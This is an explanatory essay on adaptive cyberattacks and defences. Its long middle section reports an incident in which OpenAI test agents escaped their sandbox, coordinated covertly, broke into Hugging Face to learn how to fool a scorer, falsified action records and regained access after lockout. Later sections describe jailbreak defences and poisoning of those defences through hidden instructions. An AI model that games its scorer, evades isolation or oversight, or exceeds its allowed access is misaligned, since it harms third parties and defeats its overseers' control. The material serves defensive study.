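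An attacker who can't get a copy of the target can develop the attack on a similar system and then try it on the target. Debenedetti and colleagues note that developing the attack this way causes no flagged queries, but that the attack often fails because it isn't tailored to the target. Jain and colleagues' attacks, for example, worked in only 12% of trials on other models. The attacker can make the similar system a closer match by training it on the target's answers, but that system must then learn which inputs the target flags, so the attacker has to send some of those inputs.

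Even a 12% chance of success per attempt can be a useful start for an attacker. If attempts were independent and d was 0.1, the attacker would succeed before lockout 58% of the time, compared with 9% when starting from 1%. Attackers may therefore do most of their learning elsewhere and make only a few final revisions against the real target. A defender who expects hundreds of failures as a warning would then see very few.

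### How defenders learn more from each failure

Defenders can also learn more from probing, mainly by keeping a record of it. A classifier that judges each input separately treats the ten-thousandth version of an attack the same way as the first. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reviews several systems that do keep a record. Some compare each new input with earlier ones, because an attacker searching for a weakness tends to send many nearly identical inputs. Another looks for accounts that send many inputs on which the classifier can hardly decide between two labels, because attackers tend to search near the boundary between labels.

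A system that looks for similar inputs may wrongly flag a security camera, which sends a long series of similar pictures for innocent reasons. A system that looks for inputs close to the boundary may notice an attacker only after the attack has almost succeeded. And a system that keeps a separate record for each account can miss an attacker who spreads the work over many. If 1,000 accounts each send one suspicious message, no single account looks unusual.

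Facebook's system therefore shared information across accounts. By March 2011, it was making 25 billion checks a day, and it could count, for example, how often users had posted a particular link in the past hour. The fastest counters updated within 15 milliseconds, while more complicated comparisons took several seconds or up to a day. This kind of memory is useful against the attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues designed to avoid flags. Those attacks may send thousands of nearly identical images that the filter accepts, and a defence that compares the images ought to detect the pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't include such defences in their measure, so their results probably understate how hard it is to attack a system that has one.

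Defenders can also make each failure less informative. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, an attacker needed a few dozen queries when it could see the model's reasoning, and about a thousand when it saw only the answer. If each query has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to lockout, the attacker has a 97% chance of surviving 30 queries but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. Hiding information can therefore make an existing alarm system much more effective without making it more sensitive.

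The same applies to a system with several layers of protection. If it reveals which layer blocked an attempt, the attacker can work on one layer at a time. Giving every refusal the same wording doesn't help much if one layer responds noticeably faster than another. Hiding the reason for a refusal also makes things harder for legitimate users, because an employee who can't open a file won't know whether to correct a password or ask for permission.

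Defenders can also delay the attacker's discovery that an attempt has failed. Stein and colleagues described a cycle in which attackers launch an attack, Facebook detects and blocks it, and the attackers eventually notice and change it. Facebook tried to make them take longer to notice. For example, someone suspected of phishing could still see their own messages on the site, but the intended victims couldn't. An attacker might check by messaging another account under their control, so Facebook tried to mislead attackers who used such test accounts as well. Facebook was hiding its response more than postponing it, but this still delayed the attacker's learning.

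A deliberate delay could have a similar effect. If each verdict takes an hour to arrive, an attacker who needs 20 rounds of revision has to wait 20 hours. The attacker can save time by sending many versions in each round, but then more of them fail at once, because it can't learn from one before sending the next. An email can often wait a few minutes, but an employee logging in expects an immediate answer. Silent blocking also conceals the defender's own mistakes, because people don't complain about a lost message if they believe it arrived. It is also harder to hide the result from an intruder who tries to open a file, since they will usually know straight away whether it opened.

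Finally, defenders can make their systems differ from one another. Attackers can rehearse most reliably when thousands of companies use the same product with the same settings. If each company sets different thresholds or adds its own detection rules, an attack perfected on one copy is less likely to work everywhere. A failed attempt at one company may also warn the others. But somebody has to test and maintain all those versions, and a badly chosen setting may be weaker than the standard one.

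Variation within a single system may also help. After reproducing AISI's attack, Anthropic found in a preliminary analysis that choosing at random between two similar classifiers might make the system harder to defeat, even though the attack could beat either one alone. If an attacker changes a few words and the verdict changes from blocked to allowed, the new words may have worked, or the other classifier may have judged the message. To find out, the attacker has to send the same message several more times, and each one may be flagged.

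## How human and AI intruders have adapted during real intrusions

Researchers can count every failed attempt in an experiment, but investigators of a real intrusion have only what systems happened to record, and they often have to guess why the intruder did something. They can still use these records to learn whether an intruder changed its methods because of how the target responded. Such changes alone don't distinguish AI intruders from skilled people, who also look for another route when a defence blocks one.

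### How fast human intruders move

Once inside a network, an intruder usually wants to get from the first computer to more valuable ones. Security companies call the time this takes *breakout time*. According to CrowdStrike (2026), criminals took 29 minutes on average in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that this average was 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. In one intrusion, the criminals began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

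In 29 minutes, the average breakout time, a person can try several things and learn from the results. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read any output, so that intruder had probably prepared the steps in advance. A very short breakout time is therefore better evidence of preparation than of adaptation. The average leaves out intruders who never got beyond the first computer.

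CrowdStrike links the faster pace to AI and reports an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks. Breakout times can't show how much AI contributed, because better scripts or more stolen passwords would also shorten them.

### A program that rewrites itself and an agent that reads what it finds

In November 2025, Google reported on PROMPTFLUX, an experimental malicious program that prompted Google's language model, Gemini, for new versions of its code that antivirus software would not recognise. One version was meant to do this every hour. Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a network. Changes made on a timer don't depend on how the victim's defences respond, so PROMPTFLUX was closer to polymorphic malware than to an intruder who learns during an intrusion. Writing a signature for it could still be harder than for older polymorphic malware, because a language model can rewrite the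 parts of the code that those programs left unchanged.

The intruder in an attack on 10 May 2026 made more use of feedback. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes how the intruder broke into a computer running marimo, a data analysis program, through a flaw that a newer version had already fixed. The intruder found keys to a cloud account there, used them to get the key to a second server, and copied an internal database from that server. Clark, who works for the security company Sysdig, argues that a language model was choosing the steps by the end. The commands put markers between their results and limited the length of the output, which makes it easier for a program to read. One command contained a comment in Chinese meaning "see what else we can do", although the commands arrived from six internet addresses faster than a person could plausibly have typed them.

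Several steps depended on earlier results. The intruder requested a list of the secrets stored in the cloud account and, 20 seconds later, retrieved one of them. On the second server, it read a database password from a file and used it to log in to the database. Clark thinks the intruder guessed which tables to copy, because nothing on the server identified the application that used the database. But the intruder had requested a list of tables eight seconds before copying the first one, so it may have chosen from the list.

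The intruder used this feedback to find things. Clark describes no step in which it tried again to do something a defence had blocked, and many of its commands discarded error messages that would have helped explain a failure. To avoid detection, the intruder spread 12 requests to the cloud service over 11 internet addresses in 22 seconds, but it seems to have arrived with that method already set up.

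The intrusion was also slower than many human ones. The timestamps cover 69 minutes, although Clark puts it at under an hour. The intruder took 67 minutes to reach the second server, more than twice the average breakout time for criminals. Of those, 48 minutes passed between when it finished with the first computer and when it first used the cloud keys. It then found and copied the database on the second server in less than two minutes.

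Sysdig recorded another AI-driven attack through the same flaw on 29 May. According to Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, the agent escaped the isolated container running marimo and obtained credentials for the system that managed the servers. Installing the newer version of marimo would have blocked this route for both agents, however quickly they could adapt.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

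The best-documented case of AI agents changing their methods during an intrusion was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and a research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent and did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an AI agent can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It also reduced the models' tendency to refuse such requests, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment.

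Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages, and flaws in the same server let them reach the internet. They then looked for information about the test at Hugging Face.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents mainly wanted to know how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. They also found that about 1,200 agents had used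 the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, although Hugging Face writes of a single agent.

| Time in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal network | An alert led OpenAI's staff to the test, and they let it continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the package server until it stopped working | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the server, rebuilt it and closed the routes they had used |
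| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet by another route | |
| 10 July | Found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public data set | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Got confidential data from a Hugging Face server | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their first command on Hugging Face's systems | |
| Night of 11–12 July | Gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Took their last recovered action | Hugging Face had cut off their network access |
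| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face |

The agents copied four private collections of source code from Hugging Face and obtained passwords for its internal network, databases and messaging system. The only customer content they opened was five data sets that seemed connected with the test. A malicious intruder with the same access could have done much more damage. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) quotes Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira, who found that the agents had run all their destructive commands to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result.

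### How the agents replaced failed routes

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' logs and the company's own. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 groups over four and a half days. Most of these actions failed. Hugging Face could not have noticed all of them, because about 4,900 came before 11 July, while the agents were still preparing on other companies' systems and looking for a way in.

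The clearest example of an agent changing its route comes from OpenAI's side. On 9 July, an agent that had already gained control of its own test machine tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent then reached the internet through the package server. In another example, agents tried and failed to become administrators of the rebuilt package server on 9 July, then succeeded on 13 July by using a different flaw.

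Small obstacles delayed the agents less. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent wrote a server's address directly into a program that could not look it up. Agents also kept replacing their tools. Analysts found 544 files that the agents had stored in two public locations within nine hours on 11 and 12 July. According to SC Media, these included dozens of separately named groups of tools and four systems for sending commands to Hugging Face's servers. Many of the files were stolen data or command output, so the total overstates how many tools the agents wrote.

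OpenAI staff opened a security incident on the evening of 5 July and had a rebuilt package server running less than six hours later. Three attempts to reach the internet through it failed on 6 July. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and just after midnight the agents were online again. The quick repair did little to protect OpenAI because the server still had other serious flaws, and the agents found a route that staff had missed.

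The agents learned from each other as well as from their own failures. Early on 11 July, one agent got confidential data out of a Hugging Face server. Another repeated the method and posted it on the message board, and hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing to try it. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined the attack.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little computing budget left and pressed them to try something risky. The group lost very little when these agents failed, and every other agent could use the result. A criminal gets the same benefit by sacrificing cheap accounts to learn about a defence.

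Some of the learning happened before the intrusion. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet through the package server. In some training tasks, agents got around the intended limits and were rewarded for a correct answer, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during one training run. The agents that started work in July may therefore have been inclined to look for weaknesses in their surroundings from the start.

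With hundreds of agents trying different things, some would probably have found a way in without learning anything from the others. Counting failed actions therefore isn't enough to distinguish luck from learning. The agents' messages are better evidence because they contain results that other agents later used. They also show a lot of waste, including duplicated work and conflicts between agents.

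The agents were not faster than human criminals in every respect. About two hours passed between their first command on Hugging Face's systems and the first evidence that they were running commands on several parts of its data-processing system. They took nearly four hours to gain full control of one of the underlying machines. Both times are well above the 29-minute average, although Hugging Face may be harder to move through than a typical victim. Hugging Face recovered records of 7,677 actions from 11 July, the busiest day, or about one every eleven seconds, which is a modest pace for several hundred agents.

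The AI agents' advantage was that they could keep trying many routes for days. Hugging Face stresses how many paths an AI agent can test and how quickly it can replace those that fail. The individual techniques were familiar, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the speed and autonomy as what was new.

### How the intrusion ended

Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced warning signals during the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the systems ranked these signals too low in urgency and that nobody connected them in time. The agents made most of their progress on a Saturday and Sunday. Their last recovered action was on Monday afternoon, 46 hours after they ran their first command at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published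 on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, after software using a language model linked the separate signals.

The attack had begun to weaken before Hugging Face cut off the network access. By the morning of 12 July, many agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The remaining agents had found little that would help them fool the scorer. The number of recovered actions fell by half that day. An attacker with a more valuable goal and the money to keep the agents running might have used the extra day to do serious damage.

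OpenAI had three chances to stop its agents, each after an alert. After the first alert, on 27 June, the staff on duty decided the test could continue. After the second, on 5 July, they repaired the server but did not recognise how important the messages between agents were. The third, on 19 July, led them to shut the tests down, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The shutdown took more than five hours to begin, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

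One group of agents active that day used a model that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. These agents found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had left on the package server before being shut out, and used them to regain administrator access. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages.

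### Getting past a block and staying unnoticed

These records are strong evidence that AI agents can persist and replace blocked routes, but weaker evidence that they can work out what a defence looks for and then avoid it. The agents were conspicuous inside OpenAI's network. Their scan set off one alert, their requests overloaded a server used by the whole research environment, and their activity on 19 July set off another alert.

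The kind of feedback they received may explain this. Intruders can learn which actions a defence blocks much more easily than which actions it reports. An agent that cannot open a connection sees the refusal immediately and can try something else, but a silent alert goes to an analyst without the agent seeing it. When OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June, the agents had no sign that anybody had noticed the scan.

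In its findings on malicious use, Google reported that agentic frameworks, software that lets a language model run hacking tools and read the results, change tactics according to what the target returns. It also found that they "trade stealth for velocity". A defender who acts on early alerts may have a good chance of stopping such an attacker, since the attacker's chance of succeeding before lockout depends on how many failures the defender allows.

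The agents disguised some of their activity at Hugging Face. They encoded their programs and the stolen data, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. They also sent commands through ordinary public websites that no defender would sensibly block, including Hugging Face's own. Human intruders have long used similar methods, so the agents could have chosen them without learning anything about Hugging Face's defences. Encrypting the files also kept strangers from reading data the agents had left on public pages.

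The agents put far more effort into deceiving the scorer. They expected it to read the record of each agent's actions and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so many worked on ways to falsify those records. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification, all of it on a small scale, in about 7% of the records they examined. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

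Agents also arranged for programs to send information about the scorer back to the message board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. They were trying to get the feedback that a silent detector does not provide. The scorer didn't check for cheating in the way they expected, and by 13 July they still had no way to erase evidence from earlier in their records. Even so, hundreds of agents had cooperated to defeat a detector once they expected one. If an attacker instructed similar agents to avoid a company's security team, they might be much quieter than the agents of July 2026.

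### Criminals, states and accidents

The cases differ in who was responsible. The July intrusion was unintended and happened during a test. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had removed safeguards, trained one of the models to persist and paid for a huge amount of computing. A criminal using a public model would have to get around its refusals and pay for each agent, but could choose a target and tell the agents to stay hidden. OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make the agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems in the test. That is reassuring about accidents with released products, but it doesn't apply to someone who deliberately gives an agent the opposite instructions.

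The intrusions Sysdig recorded were deliberate. Clark does not identify the person or group behind the 10 May intrusion, and a comment in Chinese is poor evidence of who it was. Known state use includes a China-linked campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, the group behind it used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to organise reconnaissance and intrusions against about 30 targets. The same page describes an operator with no known link to a state who used two AI services to attack nine Mexican government bodies over about seven weeks, work that would previously have needed a team. Both cases are good evidence that AI lets attackers take on more targets, but weaker evidence of how often an AI system revised a step because a defence had blocked it.

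The July case may look more adaptive partly because investigators could see more of it. They had the agents' reasoning, the messages between agents, and logs from both the attacker's and the victim's systems. Sysdig had only the commands that reached the target, and its most detailed evidence covers less than two minutes, during which nothing seems to have blocked the agent. The agent may have been able to revise failed attempts even though this short record doesn't show it doing so.

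### What defenders changed after July 2026

JFrog, which makes the package server, released fixes for the flaws. Willison counted eight in one release that JFrog credited to OpenAI's staff. The fixes protect other companies that use the product, which is the benefit defenders hope to get from a first victim. Elastic, a security company, matched each stage of the attack with detection rules already in its products. That fits with the intrusion at Hugging Face, where the main difficulty was recognising which signals mattered.

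Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, including at weekends. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

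OpenAI restricted its test agents' network access and began requiring stronger isolation for the riskiest agents. It added decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them, and is developing tools to stop every copy of a test at once. It also shut down the research model and locked away its files.

The largest change was to monitoring. OpenAI now has AI systems check the written reasoning and actions of its most capable models during training and testing. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. That total of an hour is much shorter than the five and a half hours of 19 July, but still twice the average breakout time for human criminals.

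OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It calculated this knowing what the agents had done, and a monitor may do less well on behaviour nobody has seen before. The method also requires reading the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI could do because it was running them. Hugging Face could not, and neither could any company attacked by a criminal's agents.

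## Whether a defence can change before the intrusion ends

Most of what companies change after an intrusion helps with the next one. Whether a change can help the current victim depends on how long the intruder needs and how quickly the defender can act. The American security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, proposed comparing the two directly. A system is secure against an attack if

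*P > D + R*

where P is how long the protection holds the attacker up, D is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and R is how long the defender takes to react. Makers of bank vaults already think this way, since they rate a vault by how long it resists a cutting torch. A vault that lasts an hour is good enough if the police arrive in ten minutes.

For computer networks, Schwartau sets P, the time that protection holds, to zero, because nobody knows how long a firewall will withstand a new attack. The intruder then has D + R, the time taken to detect and react, to do damage. In one example, software detects the intruder in 10 seconds and takes two minutes to notify somebody, who needs five minutes to get to a computer and two more to fix the problem. That gives the intruder 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Schwartau warns that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, from 5 p.m.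 on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday. In an article for Times Higher Education, Schwartau advises companies to speed up detection and reaction, which they can measure, and to rely less on protection, which they can't.

Whether a defence can change before the intrusion ends depends on the attacker's speed and goal as well as on the defence. Copying one file, for example, takes much less time than encrypting every computer in a company.

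### Lockout, a local rule and a general update

In Schwartau's examples, the defender reacts with means that already exist. A defender who has to develop a new way of recognising the attack needs more time, and the rule becomes

*P > D + B + T + S*

where B is the time to build the change, T the time to test it and S the time to send it to the machines that need it.

A defender who decides that an account or machine is misbehaving can lock it out without knowing which flaw the intruder used. The intruder can't restore a revoked password by rewriting its tools. But a lockout fails if the intruder has another way in, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they regained access with a signing key that earlier agents had left behind.

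A local rule applies only on the victim's network and recognises something specific to the intruder, such as the server the intruder's program contacts. It can be crude because it only has to work there, perhaps for only a week. If nobody at a dental practice uses a remote-control program, the practice can ban it. An antivirus company that banned the same program for all its customers would also block those who use it legitimately, so a general update needs much more testing.

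The table works through an example with invented times, for one intruder who needs an hour and another who needs four days.

| | Lockout | Local rule | General update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the intruder | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Decide, or analyse the attack and write a rule | 15 min | 30 min | 6 h |
| Test | none | 1 h | 8 h |
| Put into effect | 5 min | 5 min | 24 h |
| Total | 30 min | 1 h 45 min | about 38 h |
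| Before a one-hour intrusion ends? | Yes | No | No |
| Before a four-day intrusion ends? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the lockout helps the victim of the one-hour intrusion. Even if AI wrote the local rule instantly, that response would take an hour and a quarter in total, which is still too long. All three responses arrive during the four-day intrusion, but this depends heavily on quick detection. If detection takes two days, about as long as Hugging Face took to cut off its intruders, even a lockout comes halfway through the intrusion, when an intruder copying data at a steady rate would already have half of it.

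A new rule also has to detect something the intruder still needs. A perfect signature for the email that got the intruder in does nothing to remove them afterwards.

Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, trained a program to defend a simulated company network. The program can look for suspicious activity, set up decoys, remove malicious files or restore a machine to a known safe state. The defender loses points each time it restores a machine, because this interrupts the people using it. The attacker neither gains nor loses from the interruption, although a real extortionist might want to cause one.

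During an attack, the program can choose different responses but does not learn new ones. When Potteiger and colleagues gave the attacker new abilities, they had to train an attacker to use them before they could retrain the defender. One new ability was a stealthier way of breaking into a machine, which the defender's monitoring detected 10% of the time instead of 95%. If each break-in has an independent chance of detection, the first alert comes after ten break-ins on average instead of about one. Because D has grown, the defender may be too late even if it reacts as fast as before.

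### Building a new defence from one failure

AI has probably shortened B more than any other part of the release cycle. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences for language models within hours of release, so the researchers tried to repair defences quickly rather than build one that never failed.

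The method starts with a single successful jailbreak. A language model writes up to a thousand variations that use the same trick for different harmful requests, and the defender retrains a classifier on them together with ordinary requests. After seeing one example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, the best version reduced the attack success rate, measured per harmful request, by a factor of more than 240. The factor was more than 15 against variants it had not seen, such as a Morse code variant of a jailbreak that hid requests in simple ciphers. Without the generated variations, the retrained classifier let through about 12% of attacks across both tests, compared with 1.3% when it had all of them.

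Peng and colleagues chose the unseen variants in advance, so nobody was searching for a weakness in the updated classifier. They also assumed that the company recognises a harmful answer only after sending it. They concluded that rapid response works best when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers to do anything dangerous. It may also help if people first try a new jailbreak on something mild, such as making the model swear, because the company can learn about it before anyone uses it for something worse.

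*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic now uses the method as part of the safeguards on its more dangerous models, and that OpenAI has proposed a similar approach for agents.

Self-Evolving Defense, which Le and colleagues published in September 2026, needs no retraining. It keeps a library of written policies, each describing when it applies, what to look for and how to respond. Before an AI agent starts a task, the system adds up to three relevant policies to its instructions, along with more general policies that cover them. After the agent finishes, another language model call reviews everything it did. If the review finds something harmful, the system writes a policy against that kind of failure, then merges it with similar policies or files it under a more general rule. One such policy is to refuse harmful requests that ask the agent to play an AI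 with no restrictions.

The researchers tested the defence with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Two automated attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, could revise their prompts based on the agent's replies. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which the attacker eventually succeeded. Llama Guard 3 is a fixed classifier.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Self-Evolving Defense |
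|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 29.3% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 15.6% | 10.5% |

The fixed classifier barely reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success. The learning defence reduced it a great deal on the weakest model and less on the two that were already harder to attack.

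The defence, however, learns only after each run of the agent has ended. It discards runs in which the agent refused or did nothing harmful, so it learns only from successful attacks and misses the failures that the attacker learns from. In one series of 100 harmful requests, the first few attacks succeeded because the defence's library was still empty, and most of the later ones failed. If each request had been an attack on a different company, the defence could have started protecting the others only after attacks on the first few had succeeded.

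Much of that protection doesn't depend on continuous learning. In another series, X-Teaming attacked GLM-5.2 and succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defence, 13.4% with a library that the researchers froze after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% with a library that kept growing. So an organisation could get more than two-thirds of the benefit from policies written earlier, and the system can start with a library built from old attacks. That helps the next victim, and also the current one if the attack resembles an old one.

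What the defence learns depends on the judge. It learns nothing from a successful attack that the judge misses, and if the judge mistakes legitimate work for an attack, it learns to block that kind of work. Le and colleagues saw the second error in a set of harmless tasks, some of which included steps that look suspicious on their own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked some of these tasks as harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar ones. The agent scored 66.9% on the harmless tasks without any policies, 64.7% with a frozen library of policies and 63.1% with a library that kept learning.

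The judge used the same underlying model as the agent, and the researchers did not test how a better or worse judge would change the results. Judging is also easier in this study than in a company's network, because one transcript contains the whole attack and the harmful answer. A company may not find out that someone has copied its customer records until the records appear for sale.

### When the attacker gets another turn

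*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) went further by letting an attacker respond to the updated defence. CAITLYN protects AI agents from prompt injection. A fast part checks incoming text with a library of small programs and language model prompts. A slower part collects attacks that got through and writes new rules to catch them.

The researchers tested CAITLYN with 200 attacks that hid false information in files, search results and web pages. In one, a file lists a company's real security contact and then, in a less noticeable field, an address that belongs to the attacker. The attacks succeeded 77% to 80% of the time before the update, depending on the agent, and about 39% of the time afterwards. CAITLYN wrote its rules from failures on half of these attacks, so this result overstates how well the rules would work on new ones. In a separate test on 100 attacks that CAITLYN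 had not used to write rules, learning one family of attacks after another raised detection from 16% to 30%.

The researchers then gave another language model the text of the new rules and asked it to rewrite 113 attacks that the rules had blocked. The model had up to five attempts at each attack and was told only whether CAITLYN had blocked the attempt. It could not succeed in 50 cases, because the rules matched the attacker's own target, such as a particular address, which it was not allowed to change. It got 38 of the other 63 attacks (60%) past the rules.

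One further update restored detection of all 38, but false positives on a set of harmless texts rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. At that rate, a company whose agents read 10,000 harmless documents a day would get 200 false alarms a day instead of 40.

Liang and colleagues conclude that continuous updating closes such gaps quickly. But their experiment stopped after the defender's turn, and they do not report what happened when the attacker tried to rewrite the 38 attacks again. The perfect score was also guaranteed once CAITLYN accepted the rule, because it accepts a new rule only if the rule catches every example that prompted it. The result shows that a single rule could cover all 38 attacks with a modest increase in false positives, but not that the rule would catch further attacks.

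Suppose the contest had continued, with the attacker getting past each new set of rules 60% of the time and each update adding another 1.6 percentage points of false positives. After five updates, the defence would wrongly flag 8.4% of harmless texts, and the attacker would still get through 60% of the time. The real numbers could be much better, because the attacker might run out of ways to rewrite the attack, or they could be worse. An experiment that alternated the two sides for ten or twenty rounds would give much better evidence of whether fast updating works in the long run.

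CAITLYN's attacker could read the rules, which a real attacker would usually have to infer. But it had five attempts, which is very few for an automated attacker.

### Why defenders can't simply go faster

Generating a rule takes little time, but testing it can take much longer. To be 95% confident that a rule flags fewer than one in a thousand harmless inputs, a defender has to test it on about 3,000 harmless inputs without a false alarm. A large company may have these on file and can run the test in minutes. Stored records are less useful for rare events. For example, a rule that blocks a payroll program may look harmless for four weeks if the program runs only once a month.

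CAITLYN's first check is much less demanding. It tests each rule on five harmless texts and allows one false alarm. If the texts were a random sample, a rule that wrongly flagged a fifth of all harmless text would pass about 74% of the time. A second filter therefore removes overly broad rules. The system ran its rule-writing process 77 times while preparing for the main test, and 59 of those runs produced nothing acceptable. The other 18 produced 24 rules, and the second filter removed 20 of them.

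The designers also deliberately slowed the system down. By default it waits an hour between runs and makes no more than ten a day, because an attacker could otherwise flood it with suspicious material and run up the bill. If the system has seen only suspicious behaviour and has no captured example of an attack, a new rule starts in a trial mode that records matches but blocks nothing. The trial lasts seven days or 50 scans, and to pass, the rule must produce at least one confirmed catch and no false alarms. These precautions are sensible, but a one-hour intrusion could start just after one run and finish before the next.

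A rule can also fit past attacks too closely. The four rules that passed CAITLYN's filter match a particular combination of features, including text length and a certain way of running a command. They almost eliminated three of the nine families of attack, but four other families, which worked differently, still succeeded at least 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues found the same problem with text patterns, which did very well against the kinds of jailbreak they were built from but much worse against unseen variants. Their retrained classifier generalised better.

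An attacker can *poison* the learning process by supplying examples that teach the defence the wrong lesson. Huang and colleagues did this to a copy of the rapid response method. Inside jailbreaks, they hid instructions to the language model that writes the variations, which made it produce misleading training examples. The classifier then learned from these examples as if they were real attacks.

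Corrupting 1% of the training data was enough to make the retrained classifier block up to 100% of harmless requests of a chosen kind, such as questions in a particular format. An attacker could use this to make a service useless for lawyers, for example, without other users noticing. In another version of the attack, the classifier missed up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a feature the attacker had chosen. Neither problem was large without poisoning.

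The same researchers tested two remedies. A model that screened the examples before use missed about one in ten poisoned examples. The other remedy was to replace the model that writes the variations with MetaSecAlign, which its developers had trained to ignore hidden instructions. This completely stopped the one attack the researchers tried on it. But they did not adapt that attack to MetaSecAlign, and other researchers have broken that model with adaptive attacks. Huang and colleagues think a defence may have to give up some speed or ability to generalise to resist poisoning.

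Having a person check each example would make poisoning harder but take time. CAITLYN requires a human expert to review rules before companies share them, and sharing is off by default. A company's own rules can take effect without that review. This is a reasonable compromise, because sharing a poisoned rule could spread the harm from one company to all of them.

### What a bad update costs

An update can do damage even if nobody attacks it. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a defective file through its fast route for new detection rules. The file was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, which defenders want quickly. CrowdStrike tested full versions of its software in stages, but it sent the faster updates to everyone at once.

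Withdrawing the file after 78 minutes protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others could not stay on long enough to download a correction. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, because the company could no longer correct the mistake remotely, much as NASA could not with the Viking lander.

After the outage, CrowdStrike said it would send detection rules to a small group of computers first, watch for problems and then gradually add more computers. It also promised customers more control over when they receive these updates. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected computers and CrowdStrike had noticed the problem in the same 78 minutes, roughly 80,000 machines would have crashed instead of about 8 million.

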